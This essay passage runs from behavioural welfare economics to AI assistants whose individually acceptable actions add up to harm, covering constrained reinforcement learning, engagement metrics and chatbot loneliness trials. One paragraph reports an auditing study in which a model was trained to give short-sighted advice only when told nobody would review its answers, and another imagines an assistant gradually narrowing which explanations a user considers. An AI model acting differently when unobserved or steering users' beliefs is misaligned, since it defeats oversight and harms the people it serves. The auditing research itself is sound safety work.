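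Some defenders reply that no inner agent is necessary. *The Econ Within or the Econ Above* distinguishes procedural from structural rationality and relies on the structural kind, which roughly means that a person's attitudes fit together, however she arrived at them. This avoids the doubtful psychology, but Nora could make her attitudes fit together either by wanting to stay sober on both days or by wanting to drink on both.

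The philosopher Daniel Hausman offers a better reply. According to Infante and colleagues, he thinks that preferences are only evidence of what is good for a person, and that satisfying them is not what well-being consists of. They are good evidence when she is well informed, concerned with her own interests and free of distortions such as addiction or inattention. An economist who gives less weight to what Nora wants at her third glass is then making a claim about when she is a good judge, not about her true self. *‘On the Econ within’* (2016), the answer to Hausman by Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, acknowledges that he doesn't fully endorse the approach they criticise.

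Infante and colleagues suggest two alternatives. Economists could adjust inconsistent choices to fit a model, as a doctor might when deciding for an unconscious patient, without claiming to have discovered what the person really prefers. Or they could adopt Sugden's "opportunity criterion", which respects people's choices without asking what preferences lie behind them. But Nora's choices also reduce her later opportunities, because she can no longer do many things once she is ill. Someone who values opportunity still has to decide whether to count the options Nora has tonight or those she has over her lifetime.

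Thoma (2021), in *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics*, considers Sugden's criticism powerful and argues that economists who want to avoid paternalism must rethink the basis of their welfare measures. According to *Preference purification in behavioural welfare economics*, these economists can either require that a person's welfare not depend on the context in which she chooses, or treat her choices as decisive even when context changes them.

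The objection is strongest when an economist tries to say exactly how much someone should have drunk or how long she should have used her phone, and much weaker when the question is whether the whole series went badly. The self-torturer prefers setting 0 to setting 1,000 whenever he compares them, and Nora never preferred ruined health to a more moderate social life, so we can say they ended up worse off without correcting their preferences or looking for hidden ones. The phone experiment is in between. Participants wanted less use beforehand, and those with limits later reported that their use was closer to their ideal, so only their choices in the moment favored more use. This supports the long view, though it can't prove that the excess was 48 minutes and not 20.

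### When the long view is wrong

Someone can also go wrong by always favouring the future. Suppose Nora buys a bottle of wine that gets better every year, like the one in the philosopher John Pollock's puzzle about choosing the best option. Each year she prefers to wait another year, because the wine will be better and she hardly minds the delay. If she waits every time, she dies with the bottle unopened. A measure that counted each decision to wait separately would record a series of gains, although she never drank the wine.

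The same can happen with holidays, rest and time with friends. In *Repenting Hyperopia* (2006), Ran Kivetz and Anat Keinan found that people's guilt about indulging tends to fade with time, while their regret about missing pleasures tends to grow. If Nora gave up every evening with friends to protect her liver, an economist who counted only internalities might find nothing wrong, since she would not have harmed her later self. Tiberius's account would count the loss of her friendships.

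Nora could also set a limit that is too strict, or one that no longer suits her. Allcott and colleagues point out that a commitment that can't be relaxed may lock people into choices they regret, while one that is too easy to relax hardly restrains them. They gave some participants limits that could be extended only after a delay of two, five or twenty minutes. If the temptation passes quickly, a person who still wants more time after the delay may have a good reason, so the delay gives some evidence about whether the limit or the person's present wish is the better guide.

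### What to record

An assessor judging how a series of choices affected someone would first have to decide what period to consider. A week of Nora's drinking consists almost entirely of pleasant evenings, while the full twenty-five years include an illness. Participants in the phone experiment had reduced their use for at most six weeks when they reported their well-being, so the results can't show what ten years of lower use would do. The period should also be long enough to include the pleasures that someone is postponing, because otherwise the assessor would mistake the unopened bottle for a success.

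Within that period, the assessor would keep a running total for each person, because an average of 48 excess minutes doesn't show that one participant had 5 and another had 120. Nora's total would include the evenings she drank and her blood test results, but also the evenings she spent with friends, since a record of harm alone would always favour abstaining.

The assessor would also need Nora to say what she would find unacceptable, in terms she can recognise when it happens, such as being too ill to sing in the choir. The assessor should ask her more than once, before a party as well as the morning after, and date each answer. If her answers agree, nobody can fairly say that the assessor imposed a standard on her. If she lowers the standard each time her health gets close to it, the earlier answers will show this. She may have a good reason to change her mind, but the assessor could then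 ask what it was.

Finally, the assessor would record how much of the change the person could still reverse. The self-torturer can never turn the dial back. Phone habits seem easier to reverse, since most of the reduction that the bonus produced had disappeared within six weeks of the last payment. Nora's liver may recover if she stops drinking early, because early damage from alcohol often heals, but severe scarring usually remains. Two people who have drunk on the same number of evenings may therefore differ greatly in how much damage they can still reverse, and a blood test taken while the damage can still heal is more useful to Nora than a complete record of it at sixty.

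## What follows for systems that make many small decisions for a user?

So far, Nora has taken every step herself, but by late 2026 she can leave many of them to software. Recommender systems choose which video or post she sees next, and AI agents shop, book and write messages through her accounts. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024) defines an advanced assistant as an artificial agent that plans and carries out sequences of actions for a user, in line with the user's expectations. Nora expects each action to be acceptable and also expects to stay healthy, but an assistant can take acceptable actions every day that together harm her health.

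### A week of meals

Suppose Nora lets an assistant order all her meals. Too much sodium raises blood pressure, so she tells it that no meal may contain more than 900 milligrams. The assistant orders three meals a day with 900 mg each. All 21 meals in a week follow her rule, but together they contain 18,900 mg. The World Health Organization's limit of 2,000 mg a day allows 14,000 mg a week.

Having the assistant ask her to confirm each order wouldn't help much. She would see a meal within her cap and approve it, 21 times in a row. The experiments on narrow bracketing found that people often fail to consider two decisions together even when both are on the same screen, and her orders are spread over a week.

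A lower cap of 666 mg on each meal would work, since 21 meals would then contain at most 13,986 mg. But this cap would also rule out a 900 mg bowl of ramen in a week when Nora otherwise eats lightly. If she limits the weekly total instead, the assistant can order eleven meals with 900 mg each and ten with 400 mg each, for a total of 13,900 mg.

### Limits on each step and on the total

Computer scientists often describe such problems as constrained Markov decision processes. At each step t, the system is in a state s and takes an action a, which brings a reward. The state and the action determine how probable each possible next state is. The action also has a cost, c(s, a), which in this example is the sodium in a meal. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compare seven ways of limiting such costs. Nora's rule limits every step:

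c(sₜ, aₜ) ≤ 900 for every meal t

One of the most popular formulations limits the expected total instead:

E[c(s₁, a₁) + c(s₂, a₂) + … + c(s₂₁, a₂₁)] ≤ 14,000

Here E stands for the probability-weighted average over all possible outcomes. If each of n steps can add as much as d to a total, the total can reach n × d, so a limit on each step guarantees that the total stays within B only if d is no more than B/n. The total can therefore exceed B even if every action was approved. A limit on the total alone would still allow too much in one step, such as a single meal with 5,000 mg.

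An expected total can also hide large variation. An assistant that orders 10,000 mg in half of all weeks and 18,000 mg in the other half exactly meets the limit on the expected total. That may be acceptable for sodium, but an assistant that kept only Nora's expected spending within her bank balance could overdraw her account half the time. For such cases, Wachi and colleagues describe a stricter formulation, in which the total must stay within the limit with certainty.

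Another formulation limits the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state. This probability is hard to work with, so some researchers instead limit the expected number of visits to unsafe states, which is always at least as large. Similarly, the sum of Nora's daily chances of illness was higher than her true risk, so keeping the sum below 10 percent would have kept the risk below 10 percent too.

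What the state includes matters as much as the limit. Without a record of past orders, the assistant is like the amnesiac self-torturer, who accepted every payment because he had forgotten the others. It can keep the average down by ordering salty meals only some of the time, but it can't make up for a salty meal on Tuesday by ordering a less salty one on Wednesday. An assistant with a record can do this and keep an exact tally for decades, which Nora never managed for her drinks.

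*Saute RL* (2022) adds the remaining budget to the state, so that the system can base each decision on how much is left. The system still has to plan ahead. If the assistant orders 900 mg meals until the remaining budget is too small for another, it will have 500 mg left for the last six meals of the week.

*Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (Yu, Bae and Lee, 2026) uses a gentler penalty. Its method keeps a tally of how far the system has gone over its allowance, and the penalty for a step depends on how much the step raises the tally and how high the tally already is. Nora's allowance is about 667 mg a meal, so a 900 mg meal adds 233 mg to the tally. Suppose the penalty on a tally of x mg is x²/200,000 units up to 1,000 mg, plus 0.01 units for each milligram beyond that. The first 900 mg meal then adds 0.27 units, the second 0.81, and the sixth and each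 later one 2.33. A light meal that lowers the tally removes the corresponding penalty. When the steps are added up, the middle terms cancel, as they do in the sum-of-steps argument, leaving only the penalty on the final tally. The system can therefore judge one step at a time and still account for the total.

Yu and colleagues prove that while a system using their method is still learning how its actions affect the world, its total excess over its allowance grows roughly with the square root of the number of steps. After 100 times as many steps, the total excess is only about 10 times as large, so the average excess per step eventually becomes very small. But the proof assumes that the system knows how much of the allowance each action uses and that no mistake can permanently prevent it from reaching better states. Nora's assistant can only estimate the sodium in a restaurant meal, and it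 cannot undo severe scarring of her liver.

Designers can also fail to limit the total if they discount later costs, as many of these formulations do. Yu and colleagues point out that a limit on discounted costs need not limit the long-run average. Suppose each meal counts 10 percent less than the one before. An assistant could order 20 meals with 200 mg each, then meals with 1,500 mg forever. The discounted average would be about 358 mg, well under the allowance of 667, even though Nora would eat more than twice that allowance at every meal after the 20th.

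### Why engagement misreads what people want

Nora can tell a meal assistant what to limit, but a recommender system usually has to infer what she wants from her behavior. Companies often measure what users want by engagement, such as how long they stay. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare such a company to a party host who refills a bowl of potato chips because a guest has eaten nearly all of them. Refilling a bowl of salad would have been fine, but the guest may have been hoping that someone would take the chips away.

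In the model, a person has an impulsive side, which reacts only to the current item, and a deliberate side, which thinks ahead. After each item, the impulsive side automatically takes the next one with probability p. Otherwise the deliberate side decides whether to stay. The deliberate side values the items at first, but after each one, with probability 1 − q, it has had enough and will gain nothing from the rest. Each item also takes time that the person could have spent elsewhere.

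Suppose a worthwhile item gives Nora 2 units of value and takes time worth 1 unit. She gets an average of 1/(1 − q) worthwhile items per visit. After she has had enough, she continues on impulse for an average of p/(1 − p) more items.

| Content | q | p | Items per visit | Value of a visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.90 | 0.50 | 11 | +9 |
| More worthwhile | 0.95 | 0.50 | 21 | +19 |
| More tempting | 0.90 | 0.90 | 19 | +1 |
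| Still more tempting | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0 | 0 |

A company that saw visits grow from 11 items to about 20 couldn't tell from this number alone whether Nora's visits had become twice as good or nearly worthless. In the last row, a visit would last 21.5 items and leave her 1.5 units worse off overall, so her deliberate side stays away. This explains why someone who uses a platform heavily might suddenly delete their account.

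Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the company wants only to make its users happy, so its mistake doesn't depend on greed. The mistake is treating each click as evidence of what the user wants overall. They suggest that companies collect even small amounts of other data to find out which content is like chips and which is like salad.

The model is theoretical, and it assumes that the deliberate side's preferences are the person's real ones. Infante and colleagues would object to this, as they do to other attempts to find a true preference behind inconsistent choices. But their objection doesn't justify using engagement as a measure, because the company would have no reason to treat the impulsive side's choices as the true ones either.

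### Training on one answer at a time

Chatbots have a similar problem. Developers commonly train them with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare possible answers and training makes the preferred kind more likely. This method evaluates single choices, because raters judge individual answers rather than how a year of such answers would affect someone.

Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, call this narrow focus on immediate preferences "alignment myopia". They review research on how sustained use may affect people's thinking, relationships, emotions and sense of control. One study followed cancer specialists for a year and found that AI made them more productive at first but that their expertise gradually declined. A rater can notice relief or saved effort more easily than lost skill. Denton and colleagues ran no new experiment,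 and they don't claim that training methods are the only cause of these harms.

In *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) ask how acceptable answers could add up to serious harm. They imagine a person who keeps asking an assistant whether a disagreement proves that other people can't be trusted. Each reply is kind, plausible and within the rules. But over many sessions, the assistant may learn which explanations this person accepts and make others harder to consider. Li and colleagues offer this as an illustration, not as evidence that it happens, and add that repetition can also help people learn or pursue their goals.

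They conclude that testers shouldn't call a system safe for sustained use just because a sample contained no bad answers. Harm from a single dangerous answer is also easier to investigate than harm that builds up over many answers, because someone can inspect the answer. If a user becomes isolated over several months, the assistant may have caused the isolation, the user may have turned to the assistant because they were already isolated, or both.

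Some researchers have started to test whether language models give short-sighted advice. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) uses questions in which a user must choose between something satisfying now and something clearly better in the long term. In one, a person who has been sober for 47 days attends a treatment programme at seven every morning, and a client offers freelance work that would require calls at 7:30 for two weeks. A second AI model scores the advice from 0, for clearly recommending the long-term option, to 100, for enthusiastically recommending the immediate one. *In-Distribution Steering* (2025) contains a simpler test that scores an answer 1 if it is short-sighted and 0 if it is not.

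Kane and colleagues trained a model to give short-sighted advice when its instructions indicated that nobody would review the answers, because they wanted to know whether auditors could detect hidden behaviour. Their results therefore don't show how often ordinary assistants give such advice.

Both tests also judge one answer at a time. This works when a single choice is clearly bad, as skipping treatment may be. But if Nora asks whether to have a glass of wine at her sister's wedding, "one won't hurt" may be good advice. An assistant that always recommended restraint would get a perfect score, even though Nora would never drink any wine if she followed its advice. To detect the problem in Nora's case, researchers would have to ask the assistant about a hundred or more evenings in a row and score its answers together.

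### Pleasant conversations and lonelier months

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) randomly assigned 981 people to different kinds of chatbot and conversation for four weeks, during which they exchanged more than 300,000 messages. In the updated report, these assignments had no significant effects on participants' loneliness or social lives. People who chose to use the chatbot more did worse, but this doesn't show that the extra use harmed them, since lonelier people may have wanted to talk more.

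A larger French trial did find harm. In *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?* (Fréget, Reshef and Senik, 2026), one group had to hold at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days, while a control group carried on as usual. The conversations made people lonelier, less satisfied with life and more depressed, and led them to eat dinner alone more often. *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that the trial included 12,365 people and that those in the AI group rated their conversations as enjoyable.

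This is the closest evidence so far to Nora's pattern, in which pleasant steps lead to a worse result. It is also much stronger evidence of cause than the link with heavier use in Fang and colleagues' study, because participants were randomly assigned to have the conversations. But the trial lasted only 28 days and tested assigned daily use, not the use people would choose for themselves. According to Fréget, Reshef and Senik's *Pre-Analysis Plan* (2026), participants recorded for themselves whether they had followed the instructions, and the researchers did not see the conversations. The trial also compared the conversations with ordinary life, so it can't show whether the AI itself caused the harm. Thinking about one's personal problems every day might have a similar effect.

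UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a smaller experiment in which 296 first-year students spent two weeks texting another student, chatting with a supportive AI "friend" or writing one sentence a day in a journal. Only those who texted another student became less lonely, and the chatbot helped no more than the journal. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) found no significant overall effect on social health after three weeks of using the companion chatbot Replika.

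Together these results suggest that chatbots do little for loneliness over several weeks, even when people enjoy them. The results don't establish that repeated use is generally harmful, and the effects probably differ between people. Osmonbekov mentions a pilot programme in New York in which nearly 1,000 older adults talked to a chatbot and loneliness declined.

### Limits, reviews and warnings

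To protect a lasting value, an assistant must act on what it remembers as well as store it. Lin, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Longitudinal Health AI Agents*, find that most health assistants treat each conversation as a separate question. Even those that store past conversations rarely connect them to a person's goals. Drawing on about 40 earlier studies, they propose that an assistant should return to unresolved problems, recognise partial progress, revise its assumptions and let the user overrule it. They haven't tested whether this improves users' health.

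Nora could begin with a cumulative limit, such as 14,000 mg of sodium a week. The assistant can enforce it more reliably than she can because it has no cravings. She could still raise the limit whenever it got in her way, so increases should take effect only after a delay, like the changes to app limits in Allcott and colleagues' experiment. A limit also protects only what she thought to count. A sodium limit would not help if the assistant made eating at home so easy that she stopped having dinner with friends.

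A monthly review could reveal this. The assistant could show Nora what her 90 orders amounted to, including the sodium, the money and the number of meals she ate with other people, and ask whether she would choose the same month again. Kahn wanted to ask the travellers at Ithaca a similar question, and the assistant can ask Nora before she suffers a lasting loss. But harm can build up between reviews. In the original example, she eats 4,900 mg too much sodium each week, or 21,000 mg in 30 days. One such month probably does little lasting damage, but a month of uncontrolled spending could leave her unable to pay the rent.

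An assistant should warn the user before an irreversible change. In *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, Ji (2026) uses the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit's distinction between opting for a new life and drifting into one. A person who opts faces the decision and knows what she is giving up, while a person who drifts gets there through habit or circumstance. Ji worries that AI can make drifting look like opting. For example, a student may choose computer science because AI makes the degree seem valuable, even though AI is also changing the jobs it is supposed to lead to. If Nora always accepts the option her assistant ranks first, she may end up in a career she never really considered.

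Wachi and colleagues describe a strict version of this safeguard, a 2012 method by Moldovan and Abbeel that requires a learning system to always be able to return to its initial safe state. An assistant that followed this rule could never send a resignation letter, even if resigning was the best thing Nora could do. A warning leaves the decision to her, and it works well for resignations and large payments, where one action closes off an option. With slow damage, such as liver damage, no single action does this, so the warning has to depend on the running total or on an early blood test.

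Developers could also judge an assistant by how its users are doing months later. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that companies should offer at least one widely available mode that serves long-term well-being, and evaluate it by delayed outcomes such as regret and progress towards goals. This would detect harm that no one had thought to limit. But it is hard to train a system on such outcomes. If Nora's blood pressure rises over a year, it is hard to tell which of 1,095 meals caused it. Anderson and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty and explain that training tends to rely on what is quick and easy to measure, such as approval of the latest answer.

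A delayed measure can also mislead. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews evidence that people's preferences change through their choices and the tools they use. People often value an option more after choosing it, especially if they had no strong preference before. An assistant trained to reduce regret could therefore succeed by making Nora comfortable with her habits instead of helping her change them. Her reports should be considered alongside evidence that the assistant can't influence by talking to her, such as a blood test.

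A limit is most useful when Nora knows what to count, as she does with sodium. She could reasonably combine it with a monthly review of everything else, which would help most where she doesn't know what to count.

### When the user disagrees

Suppose Nora has reached her weekly sodium limit on Saturday and asks for ramen anyway. Always obeying her would reduce the limit to a suggestion, but always refusing would treat her like a child. Anderson and colleagues would let users choose between an assistant that carries out requests, one that thinks with them and one that challenges them. The assistant could disagree if it briefly explained why, but users could always overrule it. They also warn that people may resist heavy-handed guidance and stop using the assistant.

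Letting Nora overrule the assistant seems right when the choice is her own dinner, especially since one bowl of ramen does little harm. But this permission has the same problem as all her others, because she could use it every Saturday. The assistant should count the exceptions as well as the sodium, and show her the totals at the next review. She remains free to continue, but she can see that she no longer follows the rule she set.

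She may also have good reasons to abandon it. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model what happens when people's values change while they rely on assistants that have learned their earlier ones. The assistant updates its picture M of the user's values V a little at a time:

M(t+1) = (1 − λ) M(t) + λ V(t)

The number λ determines how fast the assistant learns. Suppose Nora decides at fifty to accept more risk to her health in return for more evenings with friends, and the assistant updates once a month. If λ is 0.1, about 48 percent of the gap between its estimate of her values and her new values remains after seven months. During that time, its advice pulls her back towards her old values. Tomašev and colleagues call this danger "value lock-in". In their model, people also trust an assistant more when it agrees with them, so the person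 and the assistant can both hold on to values that no longer suit the person's circumstances.

They conclude that assistants should adapt more readily, but this could cause trouble for someone with present bias. Suppose a woman who wants to drink less drinks heavily for a month. With a λ of 0.9, that month would almost completely replace what the assistant had learned about her, and it would start ordering wine. No single speed of adaptation is right for both a real change of mind and a passing temptation.

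Kanwal and Tran's account offers a solution, because it distinguishes short-term wants from goals, long-term commitments and general values. An assistant could respond to a new want immediately, by ordering a different dinner, but change a health limit only after asking Nora on several occasions whether she still wants it. It wouldn't treat her behaviour alone as a change of mind. This would delay a sincere change by a few weeks, which matters little for a sodium limit but could matter a lot for someone whose circumstances have changed suddenly.

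Tomašev and colleagues' results come from mathematical analysis and simulations, not studies of real users. They show that lock-in could happen under certain assumptions, but do not establish how strongly actual assistants pull people back towards their old values.

### Records and false alarms

An assistant needs to know a great deal about Nora's life to review it and protect her. A year of orders, messages and appointments could reveal her drinking, her illnesses and the state of her friendships, and someone else could use that same record to exploit her. Li and colleagues point out that details shared for separate tasks can reveal more when combined, and that language models can infer private facts from ordinary text.

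Some safeguards need much less information than others. To enforce the sodium limit, the assistant only has to store the week's running total and can delete the orders themselves. Yu and colleagues' method similarly adds a single tally to the state. A monthly review needs more, but it could use monthly totals instead of complete conversations. If the details are deleted, Nora can't later recover a pattern that nobody thought to count. She might accept that loss for her messages but not for her meals.

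More monitoring also means more mistakes. Suppose 2 percent of 10,000 users have a harmful pattern, and a monthly check detects 90 percent of them but wrongly flags 5 percent of the others. It correctly warns 180 people and wrongly warns 490, so about 27 percent of the warnings are right. If false alarms are independent from month to month, a user without a harmful pattern has a 46 percent chance of getting at least one in a year. Each check has an acceptable error rate, but repeated false alarms may lead users to ignore the warnings.

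An assistant can reduce this problem by interrupting only for serious harm that is hard to reverse and leaving the rest for the monthly review. It can also report a fact instead of a diagnosis. "You have ordered wine on 22 of the last 30 evenings" is true whether or not Nora has a drinking problem, and she often knows things the assistant doesn't, for example that most of the bottles were for guests.

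### Who gains from the next step

Companies may have little reason to offer any of this. Anderson and colleagues note that usage-based prices and retention targets reward continued interaction even when a user would be better off with less. A company that earns a commission on every meal would lose money if its assistant suggested that Nora cook or have dinner with a friend.

Changing the incentives wouldn't be enough, since even the well-meaning company in Kleinberg and colleagues' model mistakes what people consume on impulse for what they value. But a company paid a fixed subscription would gain nothing from an extra order, and it would have a reason to find out which users were about to cancel. An opt-in mode helps only those who choose it, and people took up the free app limits far more often than the deposit contracts for quitting smoking. Companies that want people to use such a mode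 should therefore make it free and offer it when someone first sets up the assistant.

Nora could also keep her tally in a separate program, from a company that earns nothing from her orders. That program could count orders from several assistants together. If one assistant orders her meals, a second her groceries and a third her drinks, each could stay within its own limit while the total far exceeded her overall limit, and none of them would have a record showing this.
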